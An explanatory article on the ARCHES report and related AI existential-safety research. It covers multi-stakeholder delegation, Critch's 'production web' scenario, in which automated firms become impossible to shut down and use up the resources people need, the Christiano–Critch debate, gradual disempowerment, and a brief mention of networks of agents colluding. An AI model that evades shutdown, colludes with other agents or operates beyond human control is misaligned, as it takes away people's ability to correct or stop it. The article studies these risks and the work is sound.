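# Encultured AI and the ARCHES framework: AI safety with many people and many AI systems

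## Encultured AI, the ARCHES report and its four kinds of delegation

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, founded Encultured AI with Nick Hay to build a platform for experiments on the safety of AI systems. Protocol Labs' *Encultured AI*, a profile on a jobs board, says the company was founded in 2021 and is located in Oakland, California. The founders describe it as a for-profit start-up with a public benefit mission, and *Encultured AI (org)*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where they posted their plans, lists it as a public benefit corporation. In August 2022 the company announced its first product, a video game in which researchers could try out AI systems among ordinary human players. Its planning posts before the announcement included an appendix on related research, which cites Critch and David Krueger's 2020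 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* on what happens when many AI systems act for many people.

### What kind of document ARCHES is

The report is dated 11 June 2020, when Krueger was at Mila, the machine learning institute in Montreal. Critch and Krueger wrote it for AI researchers of any seniority who already have some interest in humanity's survival and want to know what technical problems it raises. It covers twenty-nine research directions. For most of them, it gives a comparison with human life, a scenario in which the work could help avert extinction, some existing papers to start from, and the ways the same work could do harm. Critch and Krueger included directions with dangerous side effects, remarking that leaving them out would have produced "a very empty document".

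*ARCHES* makes claims about what could happen and what might help, but does not forecast what will happen. In the preface, Critch and Krueger say that they are not trying to show that an AI catastrophe is likely, or that preventing one should override other ethical aims, and they decline to rank the twenty-nine directions. This makes the report hard to refute, but it also limits what readers can conclude from it. A direction's presence on the list is no evidence that it matters more than one they left off. On his web page for *ARCHES*, Critch also calls the report "very far from an authoritative or final statement".

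### Extinction, and AI that nobody could stop

Critch and Krueger define existential safety as preventing human extinction. The term excludes smaller harms. It also excludes futures in which humanity survives but stagnates or lives badly, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts those among existential risks. They narrow the subject because extinction is fairly concrete, and because people who disagree about what a good future looks like can mostly agree that extinction would be bad. Existential safety overlaps with ordinary AI safety. A method that keeps a self-driving car from killing a pedestrian may also work on much stronger systems, or it may work only on weak ones and give engineers false confidence. In 2020 Critch and Krueger judged that no AI system then in use posed an existential risk.

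ARCHES traces the danger to what it calls prepotent AI. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth in a way that meets two conditions. First, the change must be at least as great as the one humanity has made so far, including through farming and industry. Second, no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. Steering the change in another direction does not count as stopping it. AI that meets only the first condition is roughly what other writers call transformative AI.

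The second condition is met only if people could not stop the system even by all agreeing to. If an AI system is ruining the climate and people could agree to switch it off but never do, it is not prepotent, however much damage it does. ARCHES instead treats disagreement among people as one reason a prepotent system might come to exist, since competing teams might cut corners, or two groups might release pieces of technology that become dangerous only in combination.

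Critch and Krueger chose the term "prepotence" to avoid depending on superintelligence, Bostrom's word for an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field. An AI technology can be prepotent without being superintelligent. A virus can kill an animal without being cleverer than it, by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger think an AI technology could overwhelm human civilisation in the same way. Superhuman skill at research and engineering, or at manipulating whole nations, might also be enough. The definition also covers many systems acting together. Critch and Krueger describe an economy of automated companies that mine, manufacture and trade with one another until they no longer need human workers or customers. Such an economy could be prepotent as a whole even though nobody in particular had decided to deploy it.

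ARCHES uses the Human Fragility Argument to explain why prepotent AI could kill people. Humans need a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food, so they could not survive most of the states in which the Earth could end up. A prepotent AI deployed with no effort to make it safe would probably bring about one of those states. Coordinated safety work would lower the risk, but nobody can say by how much without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe.

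The argument's weak point is its comparison between an arbitrary prepotent AI and an arbitrary planet. Developers do not pick their systems at random, and Critch and Krueger concede that the real odds depend on how carefully people constrain what gets built. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Critch's research centre at Berkeley, went further than the argument supports when it called the threat from prepotent AI "arguably inevitable" in a three-sentence notice, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020).

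### Four kinds of delegation

Many researchers would call these problems of alignment, the task of getting an AI system to behave in accordance with someone's values. Critch and Krueger organise their report around delegation instead, in which people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. Describing the problems this way keeps humans as the ones who act and answer for the result, and it doesn't require assuming that an AI system has a point of view. The concept of delegation also still applies when there are more people or systems, whereas alignment becomes harder to define. It is roughly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what it means for it to be aligned with five people who disagree. With several systems, "aligned" could mean either that each system suits its own user or that the combination of them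 suits somebody.

The ARCHES report divides delegation into four kinds, based first on whether there is one human stakeholder or several, and then on whether there is one AI system or several. A hypothetical medical clinic that needs to schedule appointments can illustrate all four.

In single/single delegation, one stakeholder delegates to one AI system. For example, a clinic might use a program to schedule its appointments. The main concern is whether the program does what the clinic wants, such as keeping frail patients out of the 7 a.m. slot even when it is free.

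In single/multi delegation, one stakeholder delegates to several systems. The clinic now has separate programs for appointments, staff rotas and rooms. They all serve the same clinic but can still interfere with each other. For example, the appointments program might fill Friday afternoon because rooms are free, while the rota program cuts the nurses' hours because past Fridays were quiet.

Multi/single delegation has several stakeholders and one AI system. For example, three clinics might share a scanner and let one program allocate its time. The first clinic wants the sickest patients to go first, the second favours whoever has waited longest, and the third insists on a fixed share of the hours. Even if the program runs without a fault, the clinics still have to agree on what it should aim for.

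In multi/multi delegation, several stakeholders delegate to several systems. Each of the three clinics now has its own program, and all the programs book time on the same scanner. Early provisional bookings get a clinic's patients seen sooner, so every program makes more and more of them. Although each program does what its clinic asked, the scanner sits idle during hours that are provisionally booked.

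### When one counts as several

The clinic counted as one stakeholder in that example, although dozens of people might work there. Critch and Krueger allow this when an institution is so united and well organised that an AI system could treat it as a single person. They leave how united it must be as an open research question. If the doctors tell the scheduling program to keep gaps for emergencies and the finance office tells it to fill every slot, the clinic has become two stakeholders, regardless of its contract with the supplier. The number of stakeholders can also change over time. The creators of a powerful system may act as one stakeholder while building it, then fall out over how to use it once it works and more is at stake.

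Counting the systems is harder, partly because the report uses two definitions. Early on, Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, so the clinic's three programs could together be one system. Later, to tell units apart when discussing single/multi delegation, they introduce a test called operational separation. Units are operationally separated when they run on physically or virtually separate hardware, each has dense, fast connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators (the parts that act on the world), and only comparatively narrow channels join one unit to another. By this test, three clinic programs that send each other a summary every night are three systems, while three modules that continuously read and write the same live record are closer to one.

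The test is one of degree, with no threshold, and ARCHES accepts that both ways of counting are useful for some purposes. But it argues against the shortcut of treating a whole fleet of units as one agent, because that would hide the work of deciding how much freedom to leave each unit and how to divide responsibilities.

For this problem, Critch and Krueger recommend a mathematical model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each of *n* units sees only part of the situation and chooses its own action. The actions jointly change the situation, and all the units receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), which depends on the state *s* of the world and on what every unit did. A unit can therefore do badly through no fault of its own, as the appointments program did on Friday afternoon. The shared reward also limits the model to a single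 stakeholder. Three clinics with different ideas of a well-run week would need three reward functions and some way to settle the conflicts between them.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

However many people and AI systems are involved, Critch and Krueger hold that successful delegation depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, through code, training data, a typed request or some other channel. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by shutting the system down, repairing it or dismantling it. At the clinic, comprehension might mean finding out why the program keeps moving a certain patient, instruction might mean telling it to stop, and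 control might mean going back to the paper diary.

Critch and Krueger treat control as separate from instruction because shutting a machine down overrides every other channel, though they grant that a shutdown can look like just another instruction. They add that some machines have no off switch in this sense. The internet, for example, has no owner who could legitimately switch it off.

Having many AI systems creates control problems that a single system does not. A clinic can turn off one faulty program and keep operating, but turning off all its programs at once might be worse than leaving them running. Turning off only some could be even worse, because the rest would keep acting as though the others were still running. Critch and Krueger compare this with a hospital, where one doctor can safely take a sick day but all the doctors cannot do so at the same time.

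Four kinds of delegation and three abilities make twelve boxes, and the twenty-nine numbered directions fall into them like this:

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 13–16 | 17–20 | none | 8 |
| Multi/single | 21 | 22–24 | 25 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 26 | 27 | 28–29 | 4 |

Single/multi control has no entry because Critch and Krueger describe only problems there, such as the unsafe shutdown, and leave the search for research directions to their readers. Twenty of the directions concern a single stakeholder and only four concern many people with many systems, although Critch and Krueger urge early preparation for that case. This is partly because they list a direction that would help in several categories under the earliest one. Work on explaining an AI system's decisions, for example,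 is listed under single/single comprehension, although a committee could use it just as well. They also offer some entries only as samples, such as Direction 27, which represents what they call many novel challenges in multi/multi instruction.

### Which problems researchers took up first

Earlier technical agendas covered multiple stakeholders even less. Critch and Krueger compare their report with five agendas published between 2014 and 2018. Four of them, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues, do not directly address AI systems that serve more than one stakeholder. The fifth, a 2015 list of research priorities by Stuart Russell and colleagues, partly addresses the subject in a section on law and ethics.

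Five documents are a small sample, and the gap was narrower outside AI safety. Encultured AI notes in its appendix that computer scientists had long studied systems of many agents, as well as voting and other ways of combining people's preferences. Few of them were thinking about extinction, and two years after the report Critch and Hay still thought that technical research on whether sharing control of AI systems would reduce existential risk "basically doesn't exist".

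Critch and Krueger accept starting with one person and one system, which they call the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent AI into human society safely. They expect a better understanding of single/single delegation to help with both single/multi and multi/single delegation, and progress on either of those to help with multi/multi. Within the first three kinds, they expect comprehension research to help with instruction, and both to help with control, though control would still need separate work. For example, a clinic that understands why its own program books as it does is better prepared to work out why three programs jam a scanner. The expectation is plausible, but Critch and Krueger give no historical evidence of how past research spread, and they arranged the report's chapters on the assumption that it holds.

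They expect this only of research, because releasing products can work the other way. Suppose someone makes a breakthrough in single/single delegation, and companies then sell AI systems built on it to many customers. This immediately creates a multi/multi situation, even though the developers designed each system for one user and nobody has studied how the systems will interact. Society often learns from premature releases by making mistakes and correcting them, but it can't correct a mistake that causes extinction. Critch and Krueger think that incentives to copy and share any powerful system will probably appear soon after it works for one person, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. They conclude that people may need to understand multi/multi delegation very soon after single/single delegation succeeds.

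## Why aligning each AI with its own user may not be enough

Critch and Krueger base the multiplicity thesis on four incentives. Outsiders will want to own or share control of a powerful system because it could affect them so much. Its creators may fall out, especially if they doubted they would succeed and so never agreed on how to use it. In both cases, one system ends up with several stakeholders. The owners can also make money by selling copies, and rival research groups that see what the system can do will have commercial and intellectual reasons to reproduce it. Sales and imitation create more systems as well as more stakeholders.

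People might resist these incentives. A company could keep its best system to itself, for example, or a government could ban sales. But any one of the four is enough to end single/single delegation, so preserving it requires resisting all of them. The incentives to sell and to imitate already shape the market for weaker systems. By 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all selling access to competing general-purpose models.

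### Whether people could coordinate without preparing

Having many people and many AI systems is not dangerous in itself. ARCHES describes an optimistic view in which people who each have a well-behaved AI system use treaties, laws and other non-technical means either to avoid building prepotent AI or to keep it safe. Such cooperation has precedents. In 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy, agreed on protocols that computers worldwide use to exchange data.

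ARCHES also describes a pessimistic view and gives precedents for it. On 6 May 2010, competing investors' trading algorithms set off a sudden stock market collapse known as the flash crash. In the First World War, military leaders had not adapted their tactics to the machine gun and mustard gas, and casualties reached unprecedented levels. Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase.

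A few hand-picked examples aren't enough to show which view is right. Even the Montreal Protocol took 14 years, and nobody knows whether we would have that long with AI. "In place of a prediction", Critch and Krueger offer a value judgement that they call multi/multi preparedness. They think it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation, and possible solutions, before the world becomes unstable enough to need them. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can still accept this, much as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. But accepting it doesn't determine how much effort to take from other safety work, and Critch and his critics went on to argue about that.

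### Two loyal programs, two worse-off clinics

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, shows how AI systems can fail their users while remaining loyal to them. Suppose two of the clinics that share a scanner each have a perfectly loyal program, which can either book only the slots its clinic needs or make extra provisional bookings. The table gives the benefit to clinic A, then to clinic B.

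| | B's program books honestly | B's program pads |
|---|---|---|
| A's program books honestly | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's program pads | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's program books honestly, A's program can get its clinic 3 by booking honestly or 5 by padding. If B's program pads, A's can get 0 by booking honestly or 1 by padding. Padding is better for clinic A either way, and the same is true for clinic B. Both programs therefore pad, and each clinic gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both booked honestly. Making the programs more loyal to their clinics would not help, because a program that booked honestly would get its own clinic less.

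Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, proved how bad this can get. In their model, each person hands all decisions to one AI agent, and the agents then play a game against each other. An agent scores 1 for alignment if it ranks the possible outcomes exactly as its user does, and 1 for capability if it always makes the best response to what the others do. Sourbut and colleagues measure the users' loss as

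(*w*\* − *w*) / (*w*₊ − *w*₋)

Here *w* is the average benefit the users get, and *w*\* is the highest average they could have got. *w*₊ and *w*₋ are the averages if every user somehow got their best or worst possible outcome at once. For the two clinics, the loss is (3 − 1) / (5 − 0), or 0.4. Sourbut and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 1, even when both agents have perfect scores and the game has only one equilibrium (an outcome where no player can do better by changing only its own choice). For example, if each clinic got 0.99 when both booked honestly and 0.01 when both padded, and a lone padder got 1 while the other clinic got 0, the loss would be 0.98.

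This proves that such traps are possible, but not that they are common. When Sourbut and colleagues generated small games at random, users did better as their agents became more aligned with them, so single/single work still helped. They also point out that agents with better ways to cooperate would not be in a true prisoner's dilemma. If the two programs could sign a contract that fined a clinic more than 2 points for padding, honest booking would become the best choice for both. Much therefore depends on whether loyal, capable AI systems could arrange such contracts themselves.

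### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

Critch's 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gives concrete stories of how this could end in extinction. He uses "multipolar failure" to mean a catastrophe that no single person or AI system causes, and he attributes such failures to RAAPs. His everyday example of a RAAP is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who walks in front. Sometimes the easiest way to keep one person out of the restaurant is to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. Critch thinks the same may be true of AI, and that realigning or shutting down one company's system could be harder and less useful than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

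Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explained it in a comment under the username tkgilbert. He wrote that to understand such a failure, one should look at a market's structure, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, as well as at what particular firms do.

Critch's main story is the production web. It begins when competing technology companies sell software that analyses a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in sectors such as mining, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another because deals between them are faster. Eventually they need nothing from companies outside their network. One of them develops software that can also do engineering, and within a few years machines have replaced most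 of the human workers, who leave with generous severance pay.

At first, people benefit from many cheap goods. But the companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts can't help, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary for daily life to shut down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't: farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

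Critch also tells other versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, but countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure keeps favouring whoever produces faster. In response, Critch suggests two kinds of remedy and thinks both are probably necessary. Developers can give every AI system a strong preference for keeping humans alive and in charge, and society can reduce the competitive pressure.

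The stories are illustrations, and Critch wrote all of them, so their repeated ending is weak evidence. They also depend on the assumption that the most efficient option nearly always wins. One commenter objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, had been questioning Critch's position since November 2020. In a post that month, Critch had called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety". Christiano replied that if researchers solved single/single alignment, society would have two default ways to handle the multi/multi case. Firms and governments could use the same methods to get AI that served the whole organisation, and AI systems that represented individuals could take part in markets and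 democracies. He asked what danger would be left for technical research to address.

Critch answered that strengthening everyone's ability to pursue their own aims does not automatically make society safer, and might speed up its destruction. He wanted developers to build AI systems that fit into society from the start, meaning that outsiders could see the systems were beneficial and fair. He also argued that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so research that makes AI more reliable mostly brings the release date forward. Christiano thought companies trade reliability off against other qualities, such as speed, so the public would get some of the improvement.

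The production web gave them a more specific case to argue about. Christiano thought it looked like ordinary misalignment. In his view, a firm with aligned AI could also automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as its rivals, then use the proceeds for whatever its shareholders wanted. If oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as to secure electricity. He also thought that caring about people would cost a firm very little. He estimated that if one person reinvested 95% of their income while everyone else reinvested 99%, that person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the reinvestment rate, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

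Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. He imagined a board that at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without meeting, and the system obeys. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to negotiate a halt. Critch noted that antitrust law is one obstacle to such a deal, which complicates Gilbert's view that multipolar failure might call for new grounds for antitrust enforcement.

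Christiano has the stronger argument about the story as written. Critch had described the companies' true objectives as opaque products of their training, and he accepted the word "misaligned" for them. The production web is therefore better read as an account of why owners might knowingly accept less and less loyalty from their systems. It is not a case of perfectly loyal systems destroying humanity, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma perfectly loyal systems do harm their users.

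Critch also suggested that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate better than the societies themselves could. Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would share its knowledge with a Chinese one when it could make more money by selling that knowledge. Critch said that highly automated companies would be quicker to find deals that suited both sides, but Christiano still saw no reason this would favour production over human interests.

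Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would stand by. He argued that a few large powers could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep losing control over AI through competition this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at most at about 3%.

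By the end, they agreed on more than their opening positions suggest. Rohin Shah, who was summarising the debate for a newsletter, wrote that the disaster would require both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that greatly reducing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. He added that he wanted more newcomers to work on multi/multi problems, but didn't want existing alignment researchers to change fields.

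Christiano and Critch still disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage human values would be. Christiano thought the disadvantage would be tiny unless alignment itself proved difficult, while Critch expected coordination failures to make it large. They also disagreed about whether technical research on groups of AI systems was a good way to improve coordination, and they did not settle whether better alignment mainly speeds up the release of AI.

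### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of how people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. The paper cites both ARCHES and the production web, but Krueger is the fifth of its six authors, and it is not simply a sequel to ARCHES. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after them, even when every AI system does what its operator asked.

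Christiano's reply relied on shareholders keeping control of what their firms earn, but Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the advantages when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shulman's reply relied on governments, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, governments face the same pressure to automate. Critch had also become more pessimistic by the time of the paper, which quotes his 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result.

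The argument is still mostly theoretical, and Kulveit and colleagues list measuring human influence as future work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the argument and similar accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because people keep their leverage as long as institutions need them.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also address the multi/multi case. They observe that most safety methods assume a single powerful system. They think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of less capable agents. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent could find the company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth coordinate the work. Testing each agent separately would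 not reveal what the network could do, or whether its members might collude. They present this as a hypothesis about future networks and propose containing such networks in controlled markets.

AI systems that compete for a shared resource have already done some damage. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention that programs gathering training data knocked some small code-hosting websites offline by sending them too many requests. The paper's own experiment tested what happens when many users each have an AI assistant that follows instructions. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to devise strategies for three games and write them as code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that put the group first and half for a selfish one. The models produced 512 strategies for each combination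 of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

In one of the games, players have more to gain from not contributing when the group is larger. In each of 20 rounds, every player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among all *n* players. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a player who contributes gets back only 2/*n* of their own unit, so keeping it gains them 1 − 2/*n*, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64.

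Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who played in groups of either 4 or 64. After each generation, users compared results with a randomly chosen peer and were more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had done better. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the players' total reward ended up low, even though the assistants had done what their users asked.

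The result supports Critch's claim that competition can spread harmful behaviour without any assistant disobeying its user. It is a much weaker test of Christiano's reply. Willis and colleagues used small models at a low reasoning setting to save money, and their players were anonymous and could not communicate, so the players could not negotiate the kind of agreement that Christiano expects more capable systems to reach.

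## Sharing control of an AI and respecting boundaries

The two clinics whose programs pad their bookings could escape the prisoner's dilemma by scrapping both programs and jointly controlling a single one. Critch and Krueger think similar joint control could help companies and states developing powerful AI. If only one party can control a system, everyone else has a reason to build their own, and to build it first. Racing leaves each team less time for safety. A system that takes in the beliefs and values of several users would weaken the motive to race, because latecomers could still have a say in what it does.

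Shared control could also restrain risk-taking. Suppose two governments would each accept a small chance of human extinction to advance their own political programme. Neither values the other's programme, but extinction would harm both, so if they oversee a system together, each has a reason to stop the other from taking that risk. The simplest way to share control is to require a password from every party before the system runs. Two rival institutes could also give each other some control over how they use a new technology. Sharing control only works if the parties don't shut the system down so often that it becomes useless.

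Joint oversight carries its own risks, and Critch and Krueger don't claim that it is always safer. Companies that cooperate closely might collude against the public or break antitrust law, and institutions that depend on each other can fail together. Members of an oversight committee might fall into groupthink, or each might assume that someone else is watching for the dangers they all worry about. Critch and Krueger leave open how and when to share control, though they suggest studying organisations with strong safety records, such as air traffic control.

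A team that expects to win the race also has less reason to share control. Critch and Krueger suggest that a trusted third party could help rivals agree on who would probably win, so that they could join forces and give the likely winner slightly more influence. But each rival may remain convinced that it would win.

### Plans for people who disagree about the facts

People who can't settle a disagreement can still make a deal that they all like. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes the form such a deal must take when they share control of an AI. The paper studies Pareto-optimal policies, which can't be improved for one stakeholder without making things worse for another, with each stakeholder judging the policy by their own beliefs. If the stakeholders share the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the AI should maximise a weighted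 sum of their utilities (numbers for how much they value each outcome), with fixed weights. Critch and Russell showed that fixed weights can fail to produce a Pareto-optimal policy when beliefs differ.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake in half, they get 20 each. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, although neither cares about the colour. No robot with fixed weights can offer them both 27.

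Under Critch and Russell's general rule, the AI multiplies each stakeholder's starting weight by the probability that the stakeholder gave to what the AI has since observed. Suppose clinics A and B share an AI and start with weights of 0.5 each. Clinic A gives a probability of 0.8 to a flu warning this winter, and clinic B gives it 0.2. If the warning arrives, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives new weights of 0.8 for clinic A and 0.2 for clinic B. If no warning comes, the new weights are 0.2 for clinic A and 0.8 for clinic B.

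Letting poor predictors lose influence allows a deal that both parties prefer, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work. Critch concedes that the result is a little counterintuitive, and it may also seem unfair. But before the winter, each clinic expects its weight to average 0.68, so clinic B has lost a bet it wanted to make.

But losing that bet reduces Clinic B's influence over every later decision, including those unrelated to flu, and its patients never agreed to the bet. If the clinic had been certain that no warning would come, its weight would have fallen to zero permanently. A clinic might also predict badly because it can't afford good forecasts, in which case the rule moves influence from poorer stakeholders to richer ones.

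Critch acknowledges that Pareto optimality isn't enough for a fair agreement, since a policy that serves only one party can be Pareto-optimal. He adds that people may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. The proof assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have decided not to change their own. It doesn't determine the starting weights, which real negotiators would probably argue about most. A party that has lost its bet may also no longer want to honour the deal.

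### Keeping people in roles that machines could fill

Even if people share control of an AI system, competition could push them out of the economy, as in Critch's story of the production web. To illustrate how this might start, Critch and Krueger describe Alice, a business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in search rankings, so she lets one of these firms design her page. When she falls behind again, she lets it choose her headlines, and eventually it writes the whole blog.

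The last of the 29 research directions in ARCHES is to find roles in which nobody would gain much by replacing a person with an AI system. Critch and Krueger give three reasons why such roles may be scarce. People may be too slow, they may make worse decisions, and they can't produce a record of their mental workings for others to inspect, as a computer can. The third reason matters because programs that can read each other's code can sometimes prove that they will cooperate, even in a prisoner's dilemma, as Critch showed in 2019. AI systems might therefore trust one another and leave out people, whose trustworthiness is hard to prove.

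Critch and Krueger's proposed definition builds on program equilibrium, an idea from game theory. Two players each submit a program to play for them, and the programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace theirs after seeing the other's. A human-compatible equilibrium consists of a human *H*, a program *P* that models how the human makes decisions, and an AI system *Q*. It must meet two conditions:

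1. *P* and *Q* are in a program equilibrium.
2. The way *P* plays against *Q* is an excellent predictor of how *H* would play against *Q*.

The AI system can inspect *P* even though it can't inspect the person. If both conditions hold, they give some assurance that the person's place is stable.

The definition leaves open how good the prediction must be and why *Q* would rely on it. A model that predicts a person well could also help someone manipulate that person. An equilibrium also need not be good for anyone. Two programs that always pad their clinics' bookings are in equilibrium, even though both clinics lose out. Critch and Krueger warn that the same research could also help AI systems form stable groups that work badly with humans.

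### What Critch means by a boundary

In 2022, Critch began a series of LessWrong posts about a different way for people and AI systems to get along. *«Boundaries», Part 1* describes a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer network's firewall and a national border. Critch wanted a boundary to be a feature of the world that outsiders could recognise too, rather than just a rule that somebody has announced.

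He argued that utility theory lacks this concept and that bargaining theory needs it. Theories of bargaining usually start from a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Suppose clinics A and B are dividing 10 hours on a new scanner, and each can fall back on an old scanner worth 2 hours on the new one. The mathematician John Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, which here gives each clinic 5 hours. If A can credibly threaten to wreck B's old scanner, B's fallback drops to 0, and the same calculation gives A 6 hours and B 4.

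A fallback is dependable only if something protects it. For many people, the fallback is their home, where they can go and mind their own business if a negotiation fails. To find the fallbacks in a new situation, Critch would first look for a physical barrier around each party, then for a social convention that protects it. If there is neither, he would ask what the parties would have agreed to before they knew which side they would be on.

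### Inside, boundary and environment

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch turned this into mathematics. He divides the state of the whole world at each time *t* into four parts:

- *V*ₜ, the viscera, is the inside of the living system.
- *A*ₜ, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, and through which the system acts.
- *P*ₜ, the passive boundary, is the part that the outside mainly controls, and through which the system perceives.
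- *E*ₜ, the environment, is everything else.

For a person, these are roughly the thoughts, the muscles and voice, the eyes and ears, and the rest of the world. With a perfect boundary, the environment could affect the inside only through the passive boundary, and the inside could affect the environment only through the active one. Real boundaries leak, so Critch defined a measure of leakage for each direction:

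Infiltration = Aggₜ *I*(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

Exfiltration = Aggₜ *I*(*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁ ; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

Here *I*(*X* ; *Y* | *Z*) is conditional mutual information, or how much an observer who already knew *Z* would learn about *X* from *Y*. "Agg" combines the results over time, for example by averaging them. If a hidden implant copied one random bit from the outside world into someone's brain at every step, bypassing the senses, infiltration would be one bit per step. Exfiltration would rise if a device read the person's thoughts without waiting for them to speak or move.

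Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others in this way a Markov blanket. Critch calls his version an approximate directed Markov blanket, because it can leak and because its two channels run in opposite directions. A living system must also make decisions that preserve this arrangement. Critch represents these decisions with a rule that predicts the next state of the inside and the active boundary from *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ and *P*ₜ alone.

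The decision rule lets him distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia (single-celled organisms) exchange DNA, each opens its boundary to the other. If each does this by following its own decision rule, and that rule keeps working, neither has violated the other's boundary.

### A cell, a home and an argument

The leakage measures alone don't separate good crossings from bad ones, even for a cell. Sugar enters through channels in the membrane, and many viruses get in by attaching to the cell's own receptors. If those channels and receptors belong to the passive boundary, neither entry has to count as infiltration. The virus differs from sugar because it takes over the machinery inside, so that the cell stops making the decisions that keep it alive. Critch's definition can capture this difference only through the decision rule.

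*«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) gives the example of a resident who lets an electrician in to mend a thermostat. The resident consents to the electrician crossing the home's boundary for that purpose only. An electrician who rigs the thermostat to send messages from the resident's email account has gone beyond that purpose, even though the work is still electrical. Critch would like AI systems to have a scope as well as a goal, with the scope limiting what they do and even what they think about. He also allows for small, harmless crossings, such as the electrician overhearing a phone call and making a joke.

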